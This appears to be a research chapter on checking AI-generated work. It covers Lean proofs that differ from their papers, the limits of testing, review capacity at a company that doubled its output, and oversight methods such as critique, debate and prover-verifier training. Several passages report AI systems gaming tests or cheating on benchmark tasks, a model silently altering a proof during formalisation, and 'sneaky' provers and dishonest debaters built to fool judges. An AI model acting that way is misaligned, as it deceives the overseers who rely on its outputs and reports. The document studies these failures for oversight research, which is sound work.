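OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing mathematics, provides some of the best evidence on unformalised proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after revision in all eleven cases. This supports Sutherland's guess that most results are fixable, although eleven prominent papers are not a random sample.

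In another case from the same notes, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture by the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer, and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated it. The model that wrote the proof and the reviewers that passed it all came from OpenAI, so their errors may have overlapped. If someone had faithfully translated either draft into Lean, Lean's kernel would have rejected it at the faulty step.

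### When the formal proof and the paper differ

A formal proof shows that its statement is true. It does not show that the paper published alongside it is correct, because whoever translates the paper into Lean can repair or replace the argument on the way. Bastounis and colleagues tested this with a small example. The theorem was that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

ChatGPT was given an incorrect proof that factorised an expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, but the expression equals 1. When asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted. A user who saw only that Lean accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

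The same thing can happen on a much larger scale. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The model's claimed answer is no, because a solution can break down in finite time. OpenAI then released a paper and a Lean proof, but Bastounis and colleagues found that the two do not match. The published text also narrowed the claim that the company had announced, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

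The Lean proof differs from the paper in its estimate for an operation that turns one function into another. The paper bounds the size of the output's first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of the input. The Lean proof uses the first m + 5, which makes its estimate weaker. Both arguments add up an infinite series with one term for each frequency. The paper's terms shrink with the third power of the frequency, which is just fast enough for its purpose. The Lean proof uses the extra derivative to make the terms shrink with the fourth power. It also establishes a different bound on the effect of pressure, by a different argument.

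None of this casts doubt on the theorem, because the Lean proof reaches its conclusion with the weaker estimate. Hansen, one of the three researchers, believes that the Lean code contains a genuine solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues say that Lean gives no assurance that the paper is right and that the paper needs peer review like any other, but they do not claim that it is wrong.

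Whether this matters depends on what the reader wants. A reader who only needs to know that the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof, once satisfied with its statement and definitions. But anyone who wants to reuse a method also needs the written argument to be correct, because a formal proof of the main theorem doesn't show that a lemma appearing only in the paper is correct. In his survey, Xie tries to extract such methods from the October release, and he has already applied one of its lemmas to another problem.

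Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because prose can be ambiguous in ways that no algorithm can resolve. This worst-case result doesn't measure how often translations go wrong. People can ask authors what they meant, as Browning and colleagues did when a paper was unclear. Checking a particular passage can also be quick. GPT-6 Astra found the discrepancy in the lemma about derivatives in less than four minutes when asked to look for discrepancies there.

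OpenAI changed its approach for three further results announced on 26 October. One was an algorithm that would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slow certain computations must be. The company released a Lean version along with the proof, but three complexity theorists will still check it, according to Inc. Russia. Two of them helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, so they are well placed to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. For a claimed result in quantum field theory, OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it.

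### What a software test can miss

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It checks only that input, whereas a formal proof can cover all inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10^19. At a billion tests a second, trying all of them would take about 585 years.

Suppose a program fails on a share f of its inputs. The chance that n random tests all miss the fault is

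(1 − f)^n.

If a program fails on one input in a thousand, 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing the fault, and 3,000 have a 5% chance. This calculation assumes the tests resemble the inputs the program will receive in use. An attacker would instead search for inputs that cause failures. A generator that has seen the tests can also write a program that handles only those cases, so developers can keep some tests hidden from it.

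Proving a program correct removes the sampling problem but not the specification gap. For example, a programmer might prove that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order but forget to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would also satisfy this specification. A single test with the list 3, 1, 2 would expose the mistake. Concrete examples are a good check on general statements, which is why Browning and colleagues told their AI auditors to try special cases.

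Tests can accept incorrect work or reject correct work, and the second error is better documented. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects, in which a model must change the code so that it passes a set of tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require a function name that the original programmer chose but that isn't in the task description.

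OpenAI picked the audited problems for their high failure rate, so they were not typical. The percentage corresponds to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original solution can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions, so a high score may partly reflect memory. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. In a separate audit of SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind, it judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken.

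Auditing failed problems is a poor way to find tests that accept bad work, because a wrong program that passes counts as a success and is never audited. Stroebl and colleagues needed many more tests to expose such programs. Researchers can measure the problem more directly with impossible tasks, which they create by changing the tests to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that returns 5 while the test checks for 6. No program can satisfy both, so any pass shows that the model followed the tests instead of the instructions. The correct response is to report the contradiction.

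The pass rate on impossible tasks shows how a model behaves when the test conflicts with the request, which a normal score cannot show. It does not measure the share of ordinary passes that are false, because ordinary tasks can also be solved honestly.

Improper passes also make it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust. Suppose a model solves 45 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 15 and fails 40. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 45% if it counts as failure and 53% if the evaluator excludes those attempts. The model is therefore above the 50% threshold unless cheating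 counts as failure.

### Searching with an automatic scorer

AlphaEvolve, the Google system in Wei's example, depends on a program that can score every candidate. In the hexagon problem, the scorer has to confirm that eleven unit hexagons fit inside a larger one without overlapping, and then measure the larger one. A passing arrangement proves that a hexagon of that size is big enough, so the system can improve a record. Showing that no smaller hexagon would work takes a different kind of argument, however long the search has run.

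Even the first guarantee depends on exact arithmetic. If the scorer tolerates overlaps of a millionth of a unit to allow for rounding, the search will tend to produce arrangements with such overlaps, because slightly overlapping hexagons fit into a slightly smaller space. An easy remedy is to keep the scorer fast and approximate during the search, then run a slower, exact check on the final arrangement. Work on real operations has no such final check. A rule for assigning jobs to computers may score well on last month's jobs, but that cannot guarantee that next month's will be similar.

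A proof assistant can also serve as the scorer, which lets the search settle general claims, including claims that nothing smaller exists. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues describe the first large-scale evaluation of whether language models can solve open problems by writing formal proofs. Hard selection becomes a problem again here because the formal statements can misstate the intended problems. FormalConjectures, a public collection mainly of open problems in Lean, contained 3,604 statements on 2 October 2026. Browning and colleagues report that its maintainers had by then accepted 511 corrections to statements that did not match their authors' intended meaning.

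A search for proofs will find a disproportionate number of these mistakes, because a mistake in the statement often makes a hard problem easy. Suppose a collection has 1,000 open problems, of which 950 are stated correctly and 50 contain a mistake that makes them easy. A prover that solves 2% of the correctly stated problems and 80% of the easy ones produces 19 proofs of the former and 40 of the latter. The kernel correctly accepts all 59, but only about a third prove what was intended. An unexpectedly short proof of a famous problem is therefore a good reason to reread the statement, and Browning and colleagues asked their auditors to look for such proofs.

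## How much work people can review

The last premise in the case for separated evaluation is that there is enough checking capacity. A person's capacity has two limits. Reviewers have only so many hours, which limits how much of the work they look at, and within those hours they notice only some of the faults in front of them. If c is the share of outputs that people review and d is the share of faults they notice in those outputs, then

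faults that get through = number of outputs × fault rate × (1 − c·d).

Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a month, of which 5% are faulty. Reviewers look at 90% of the changes and catch 60% of the faults in those, so 23 of the 50 faults get through. AI then doubles the number of changes, but the hours for review stay the same. If reviewers spend as long on each change as before, they can review only 45% of the changes, and 73 of the 100 faults get through. If they still review 90% but spend half as long on each, and detection drops to 40%, 64 get through, even though the team's records would show the same review coverage as before.

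### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that faced this choice. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked several hundred engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on their use of commercial AI coding tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

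Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI may not account for all of this, since developers chose when to adopt the tools. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate was an increase by a factor of 1.46. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces, and reviewers had more to read in each one.

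The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of people reviewing grew to only 1.5 times. The table's counts are approximate because they come from applying the study's percentages to a total that starts at 100.

| Pull requests | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
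| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| An AI tool reviewed | 19 | 260 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled per reviewer. A reviewer can read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without commenting, so these records don't show how much attention each change got. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold.

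Review also got slower. After the target was in place, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. Part of the difference may be because the labelled work was harder. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall waiting times recovered, but mainly because the company let more changes skip human review, some through automatic approval.

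### Why a flat revert rate proves little

A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because it caused trouble. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests during the study, and the share of pull requests that merged fell only from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they say they cannot rule out some loss of quality.

The merge rate is weak evidence because it depends on the review process that had become lighter. The revert rate is better evidence, but a team reverts only the faults it notices. Suppose that 10% of changes are faulty at first and the team notices and reverts 40% of those, for a revert rate of 4%. Later, 20% are faulty and the team notices and reverts only 20% of those. The revert rate is still 4%, but unnoticed faults have risen from 6 to 16 per 100 changes. With 3.1 times as many changes, the team now misses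 about 50 faults in the time it used to miss 6.

A team may also repair a faulty change instead of reverting it. At the usage levels of April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that AI adoption had raised bug fixes per developer to 2.6 times the earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or new ones. One test found no clear sign that AI-authored pull requests led to extra repairs. In the week after one merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so authors were busier in general. The test would miss faults that other people fixed or that took months to appear.

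### Code written and software shipped

A shortage of human effort can also leave work unfinished. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from a year earlier. Adopting every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised commits (recorded bundles of changes) by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases (the packaged versions that users install) by only 30%.

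Their explanation is that each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, and that neither can easily replace the other. With the values they fitted, this amounts to

output of a stage = (0.75·x⁻³ + 0.25·h⁻³)^(−1/3),

where x is the output of the previous stage and h is human effort, both relative to their levels before AI. If h stays at 1, then a stage's output can never exceed 1.59 times its old level, however large x becomes. There are five such stages between lines of code and releases, so even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10%. Autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%.

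Demirer and colleagues call this model highly stylised and fitted it to the autocomplete results alone. Agents that work alongside the developer raised releases by 20%, more than the formula allows for a tool that only writes code, presumably because they also help at later stages. Human work may therefore limit output less as AI takes over more of the process. Review is only part of that human work, since people still decide what to build and when to release it.

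The two studies don't conflict because they measure different stages. The company merged its extra changes by giving many of them less human review, or none. On GitHub, much of the extra code had not led to releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose overall but their total use in their first three months did not. They could not tell whether the additional apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet.

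### Attention and over-reliance

More review time would not remove the second limit. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, judges missed more errors after the models were trained, even though they spent no less time looking. Heavy workloads probably make this worse. Citing two reviews of research on automation, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) and Lee and See (2004), He and colleagues warn that people who cannot keep up with a system they supervise come to rely on it too much. The rise in silent approvals fits that pattern but doesn't prove it.

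A better generator can make careless review harder to detect. If one change in five is faulty, people will soon notice a reviewer who approves everything. If only one in a hundred is faulty, that reviewer is right 99% of the time, and a colleague who reads every line would approve the same 99 sound changes. A manager could insert known faults to check who is reading carefully, though planted faults are often easier to spot than the model's own.

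Reviewers also lose some of the cues they used to rely on. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that peer reviewers long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thinking. This worked tolerably well while writing well took effort, but language models have made good writing easy to produce. The paper adds that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle, so academic reviewers have too much to read and fewer cues to judge it by. It is a position paper and gives no measurements for this claim, but it proposes the drastic remedy of having reviewers mostly ignore the writing.

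Checking can take up much of the time that delegation saves. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, a model gets it right 80% of the time, and the person redoes it by hand whenever a reliable check fails. Delegating saves time only if the check takes less than 3.2 hours (0.8 × 4). Someone who approves the work without reading it saves all four hours every time, and may never face the consequences of faults that surface late or harm somebody else.

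### An economic model of scarce checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model a whole economy around this problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They assume that the amount of work AI agents can do grows in proportion to computing power, while human time is fixed and people gain the expertise to check work mostly by doing it. In the model, agents' work adds to output only if people can affordably verify it.

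In the model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking it is

cost of checking = wage × feedback delay / experience.

The feedback delay is the time it takes to learn how something turned out. It is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling and years for an investment in a new company. Experienced people check faster but charge more. If doubling a checker's experience halves the checking time but triples the wage, the cost of checking rises by half.

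Organisations automate a task when an agent costs less than a person, and they check the result when checking costs less than they are willing to spend. Suppose agents can cheaply do 40 of 100 kinds of task, and people can afford to check 30 of those. Computing then gets cheaper, and agents can do 90, of which people can afford to check 50. People now check more kinds of work, but the share of agents' work that they check has fallen from 75% to 56%. Similarly, at the software company, the total number of commented reviews rose while the share of changes they covered fell.

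Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen, partly because automating junior work removes the training that produces future experts. They also argue that firms that don't pay for the harm their unchecked work causes will spend too little on checking. On this view, review capacity depends partly on how much firms choose to spend, and legal liability could increase it.

Some of the scarcity follows from the model's definitions. Once a machine can perform a check, such as running a test on a small piece of code, that check counts as ordinary automated work, so "checking" includes only the work that still needs people. The assumption that unchecked work adds nothing to output is also too strong. Unchecked work from a generator that is right 95% of the time is good enough for many purposes. The model doesn't include an estimate of how quickly the checked share would fall.

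AI can also check AI-generated work, and Catalini and colleagues account for this by letting the cost of checking fall to that of an automated check, which itself falls as computing power grows. They warn that the checker and generator may fail on the same items, so that the measured share of checked work looks adequate while undetected errors accumulate. The seriousness of this problem depends on how much the errors overlap, and existing measurements show a large but incomplete overlap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, found that AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second person would. AI reviewers still added something to the human reviews, since 81.8%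 of the points that only they raised were correct.

### What spot checks can establish

If people cannot review everything, they can review a random sample. The formula for random software tests applies here too: if 1% of a large batch is faulty, 300 randomly chosen items have about a 5% chance of all being sound. A reviewer who checks 300 and finds no fault can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. In general,

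upper bound on the fault rate ≈ 3 / number of items checked,

so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 items. At half an hour each, 300 items take 150 hours and 3,000 take 1,500, which is most of a working year for one person. A single fault among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

A sample of 300 supports nearly the same conclusion about 10,000 outputs as about 10 million, so people can bound the fault rate in a fixed amount of time however much the generator produces. This is the best answer to the shortage of hours, but it limits the rate of faults rather than their number, and 1% of 10 million outputs is 100,000 faults. An organisation that can tolerate at most 100 faults a month has to check about 300 items out of 10,000, or 30,000 out of a million, so its checking has to grow as fast as its output. A sample's result also applies only to the batch it came from, so a new model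 or a new kind of task requires a new sample.

Such samples usually miss rare but severe faults. If one change in 100,000 exposes customers' private data, a sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of including one. Showing that the rate is no higher than that would take about 300,000 checks. If an organisation knows where severe faults are likely to be, it can do better by reviewing every change in those areas, such as the code that handles private data.

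The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. If reviewers notice only a share d of faults, the bound becomes 3/(n·d), where n is the number of items checked. In Wen and colleagues' first reading experiment, people noticed 59% of the wrong answers before the model's training and 35% afterwards. If reviewers with those detection rates found no faults in 300 items, the upper bound on the true fault rate would be 1.7% before training and 2.9% afterwards.

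Reviewing a larger sample doesn't help if the reviewer never notices a certain kind of fault. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes an AI-generated review that seemed competent at first but left out eleven of the papers it was supposed to cover. Someone who read a thousand such reviews without the lists of assigned papers could approve them all. Comparing each review with its list would expose the omission in minutes, but the reviewer has to know to check this.

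## AI help for human judges

Reviewers have too little time and miss faults even in work they check. The main proposed remedy for both problems is AI assistance. An assistant that points to a suspicious line of code saves the reviewer reading time and may reveal a fault the reviewer would never have found. But a reviewer who cannot judge the work may also be unable to judge the assistant's advice about it.

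### Sandwiching

Testing such help requires work that the reviewer cannot judge alone but someone else can, since otherwise nobody could tell whether the help had worked. Sandwiching, an experiment Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, therefore uses a model that is better at the task than the non-experts who question it but worse than the experts who grade the results. The non-experts get no help from the experts, so they are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a superhuman model.

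Bowman and colleagues used a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters for their simplified version in 2022. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which required specialist knowledge. Another answered questions about 5,000-word stories, with five minutes for each question, which was too little time to read the story. The researchers used published answer keys instead of the experts.

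| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, so they were not simply copying its answers. They learned to trust its facts but not its long chains of reasoning, and found it useful to ask for specific facts before asking for help with the whole question. For the stories, they asked for a quotation containing the answer and looked it up in the text. Finding a quotation takes seconds, whereas checking the model's general account of the plot would have meant reading the story.

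However, the participants could not reliably tell which of their answers were right. On the exam questions, the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 questions, but 19% of those answers were wrong. The formula for combining votes treats the participants as independent, but they had all consulted the same model.

The experiment was also easier than real oversight, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn how to question the model effectively. Bowman and colleagues excluded two people, one from each group of five, who had scored 84% and 89% without help. Sandwiching requires non-experts who lack the relevant skill, but these two were also the least likely to benefit from the model's help.

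### Critique

In critique, a model reads the generator's answer and lists what is wrong with it, usually quoting the passage each complaint refers to. A person checks the complaints and then judges the answer. The method relies on faults being easier to confirm than to find.

An early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-4 to review code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes its training. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew where the bug was, they could tell a critique that had found it from one that merely sounded convincing. OpenAI trained a reward model on these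 rankings and then trained the critic to score highly on it.

Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code where the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. But a person had already caught every bug in this set, so the result is weak evidence about bugs that people never notice.

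Critics that made more complaints found more real bugs but also reported more that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, and they reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone. Their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's, so the people mainly helped by removing false complaints.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, people who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. This comparison exaggerates the effect of reading a critique, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and people may have believed some critiques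 that reported nonexistent faults. But flagging suspect answers is still useful when people cannot reread everything.

More recent studies test whether a weak model can criticise a stronger one. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), the old model GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of questions correctly, yet GPT-5.4 agreed with the verdict in 95.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's critiques. Across eight models, correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%, while agreement on critiques ranged only from 88% to 96%. However, GPT-5.4's verdicts were treated as correct, so any fault that both it and the critic missed counted as agreement. The rate also depends on the mix of answers. If 95% of the criticised answers were wrong, a critic that rejected everything would reach 95%. The high agreement therefore may not contradict the finding by Zhou and colleagues that weak verifiers miss many of a strong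 model's errors.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) measured critiques by their effect on answers rather than by how often a stronger model agrees with them. Strong models that revised their answers after reading a weaker model's critique did better on reasoning and alignment tasks, and extra sampling could not fully explain the improvement. Poor critiques weakened the effect. However, an improved answer can still be wrong, so a critique that helps a model revise does not necessarily tell a judge whether to accept the result.

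A critic can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that such a critic may fail on harder problems, where its shortcuts no longer work. They assembled five collections of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, in which experts had marked the errors. A model has to classify each solution as flawed or not and identify any error. One subset contains arguments that give the correct verdict on a program but misidentify what is wrong with it, and the model has to detect the discrepancy.

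More information does not necessarily make a judge more accurate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gave model judges increasingly detailed records of how a piece of work was produced. The judges caught at least 99% of planted errors at every level of detail, but the detailed records made them reject about 21 percentage points more of the correct work. Some models did not have this problem. Each error broke a single requirement, and the judges were always shown a review that exposed it, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would find hidden errors.

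### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two strong models argue for opposing answers to the same question and reply to each other's arguments. After a few rounds, a weaker judge decides who is right. In training, the winner earns the reward. Proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, which would make honesty the better strategy. Experiments often compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model, the consultant, that argues for one answer. Researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

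In an early experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had models debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. A strong model judging the debates chose the right answer 75.6% of the time, compared with 92.5% for a judge that had the story. Judges became more accurate when the researchers selected debaters for persuasiveness, but less accurate when they selected consultants, which argue without an opponent, in the same way. This is encouraging for debate as a training method, because selecting for human approval without an opponent had made errors harder to detect in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

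In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks and again found debate better than consultancy. But they pointed out that consultancy is easy to beat when half the consultants argue for the wrong answer. Debate was not significantly better than letting the judge answer alone without the text.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) helps to explain these mixed results. One model proposed solutions to code and logic problems that a program could mark, and another criticised them. Debate improved on consultancy only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Debate had no effect for the two pairs of models that did not meet these conditions. Their judges also checked far less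 for themselves once a critic joined.

Removing the rebuttals from these debates made no measurable difference. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit and cost less. On problems like these, a developer might as well use critique, after testing whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Rebuttals may matter more where a critique is harder to check.

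Most of these experiments used a weak model as a stand-in for a human judge, which may be misleading. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that people became more accurate after following a debate, while models weaker than the debaters mostly didn't. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044) and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). Neither result is strong evidence about those models, since one or two such differences can easily appear by chance when a study tests several models and settings. But if people and weak models respond differently to debate, a failure with model judges does not show that debate would fail with people.

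### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate works only if the honest debater can identify the flaw in a false argument. In complicated debates, debaters repeatedly break the question into smaller ones until the judge can settle one directly. A dishonest debater may be able to split a false claim into many parts so that nobody can find the false one without an infeasible amount of computation. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

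A standard example, from Barnes in 2020, is testing whether a number is prime. Suppose the number is the product of two secret 1,000-digit primes, and the dishonest debater claims it is prime. He divides the range of possible smaller factors into 1,000 intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows the number is not prime, because fast tests can show this without finding the factors. But she can't say which interval contains the smaller factor without making progress on factoring the number, which is infeasible.

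If the honest debater picks an interval at random, she has a one in a thousand chance of being right, and the dishonest debater can then divide that interval into another thousand. He doesn't need to know the factors either. The judge sees a detailed argument in which the honest debater cannot identify any error. The same could happen with a long research argument if its errors are hidden well enough.

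*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes changing what the honest debater has to do. One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into parts as before. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each part is true. The prover then chooses an estimate and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

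In the example, the estimator can give each interval a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. The prover cannot show that any particular estimate is badly wrong, because he doesn't know where the factor is either. But together the estimates imply that one of the 1,000 claims is probably false, which undermines a conclusion that needs them all to be true. The estimates only have to be good enough that a prover with similar computing power cannot tell them from the truth. If the prover splits a part into q pieces and hides the flaw again, the estimate is off by at most 1/q², or one in a million when q is 1,000.

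The guarantee assumes stability, which means that true claims have supporting arguments whose conclusions survive small changes in the probabilities of their parts. A correct proof with 1,000 essential steps may not be stable. If the estimator gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right and treats the steps as independent, it gives the whole proof only a 37% chance, yet each estimate is too close to the truth for the prover to dispute effectively. An argument is more stable when it rests on many pieces of evidence, none of them essential, although a judge still has to work out how much those pieces overlap. Nobody knows how much useful research has stable arguments. The theorem also concerns the strategies available to the debaters, and training may not find those strategies.

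### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Another approach to hard-to-check arguments is to train the generator not to write them. In prover-verifier training, a strong model (the prover) learns to write solutions that a weaker verifier can judge. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) used a prover with two roles. The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong solutions in its sneaky role. The verifier then trained on new solutions from both roles, and the process repeated over several rounds.

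The verifier must learn to tell sound solutions from merely convincing ones, and the helpful prover must provide the features that the verifier relies on. Kirchner and colleagues found that the training also made solutions easier for people to check in limited time. They tested the verifiers by training new provers to exploit them. One kind of attack counted as successful when fewer than 20% of the solutions optimised for the verifier's score were still correct. Successful attacks became harder to find as the verifiers improved.

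This early experiment shows that a developer can train for clarity as well as correctness. But the rewards depend on knowing which solutions are correct, so developers cannot use the method to train models directly on problems that nobody can mark. The effects of training have to carry over from problems with known answers. Recchia and colleagues raise the possibility that solutions will become harder to follow as problems get more difficult, and that even the helpful prover will then produce misleading arguments.

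A stricter form, the self-proving models of Amit and colleagues, also dates from 2024. As Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) describe them in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, these models must prove their answers to a fixed verifier written by hand. For example, a model might claim that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 and give the equation 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The verifier confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 must also divide 6, so none can be larger. No generator, however capable, can get a wrong answer past this check. But someone has to know how to write the verifier, which again limits the method to problems with exact checks.

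### Dividing the judging between people and AI

Some of the best measurements of people and AI judging together come from Google DeepMind. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and asked whether each was accurate. An AI checker searched the web, collected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and took the majority verdict. They used the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict as the checker's confidence.

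The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of people recruited online was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then asked people to judge the uncertain sentences while seeing different parts of the AI's output. Search results and quotations alone raised the accuracy of individual judgements from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's reasoning and verdict were added, the gain was no longer significant. People who saw everything except the AI's confidence were right on 86% of the sentences it had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. Quotations alone improved accuracy when the AI was right and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong.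 Showing people two opposing write-ups, as in a one-round debate, made no significant difference.

Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when several people judged each uncertain sentence with the help of quotations. Practice may explain part of the gain over 89.3%, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, when participants had become better at the task, overall accuracy was 90.3% when people judged the uncertain sentences without AI help. By then, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A company that measured the benefit of an assistant only once could therefore keep using it after it had started to reduce accuracy.

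At 91.3% accuracy, about 167 sentences still have the wrong verdict. The published rates imply that the AI was confident about roughly 125 of these, so no person looked at them. Better help for the human judges could fix at most the other 42 or so. Fixing the 125 would require better confidence estimates, a better AI checker or human spot checks of confident verdicts.

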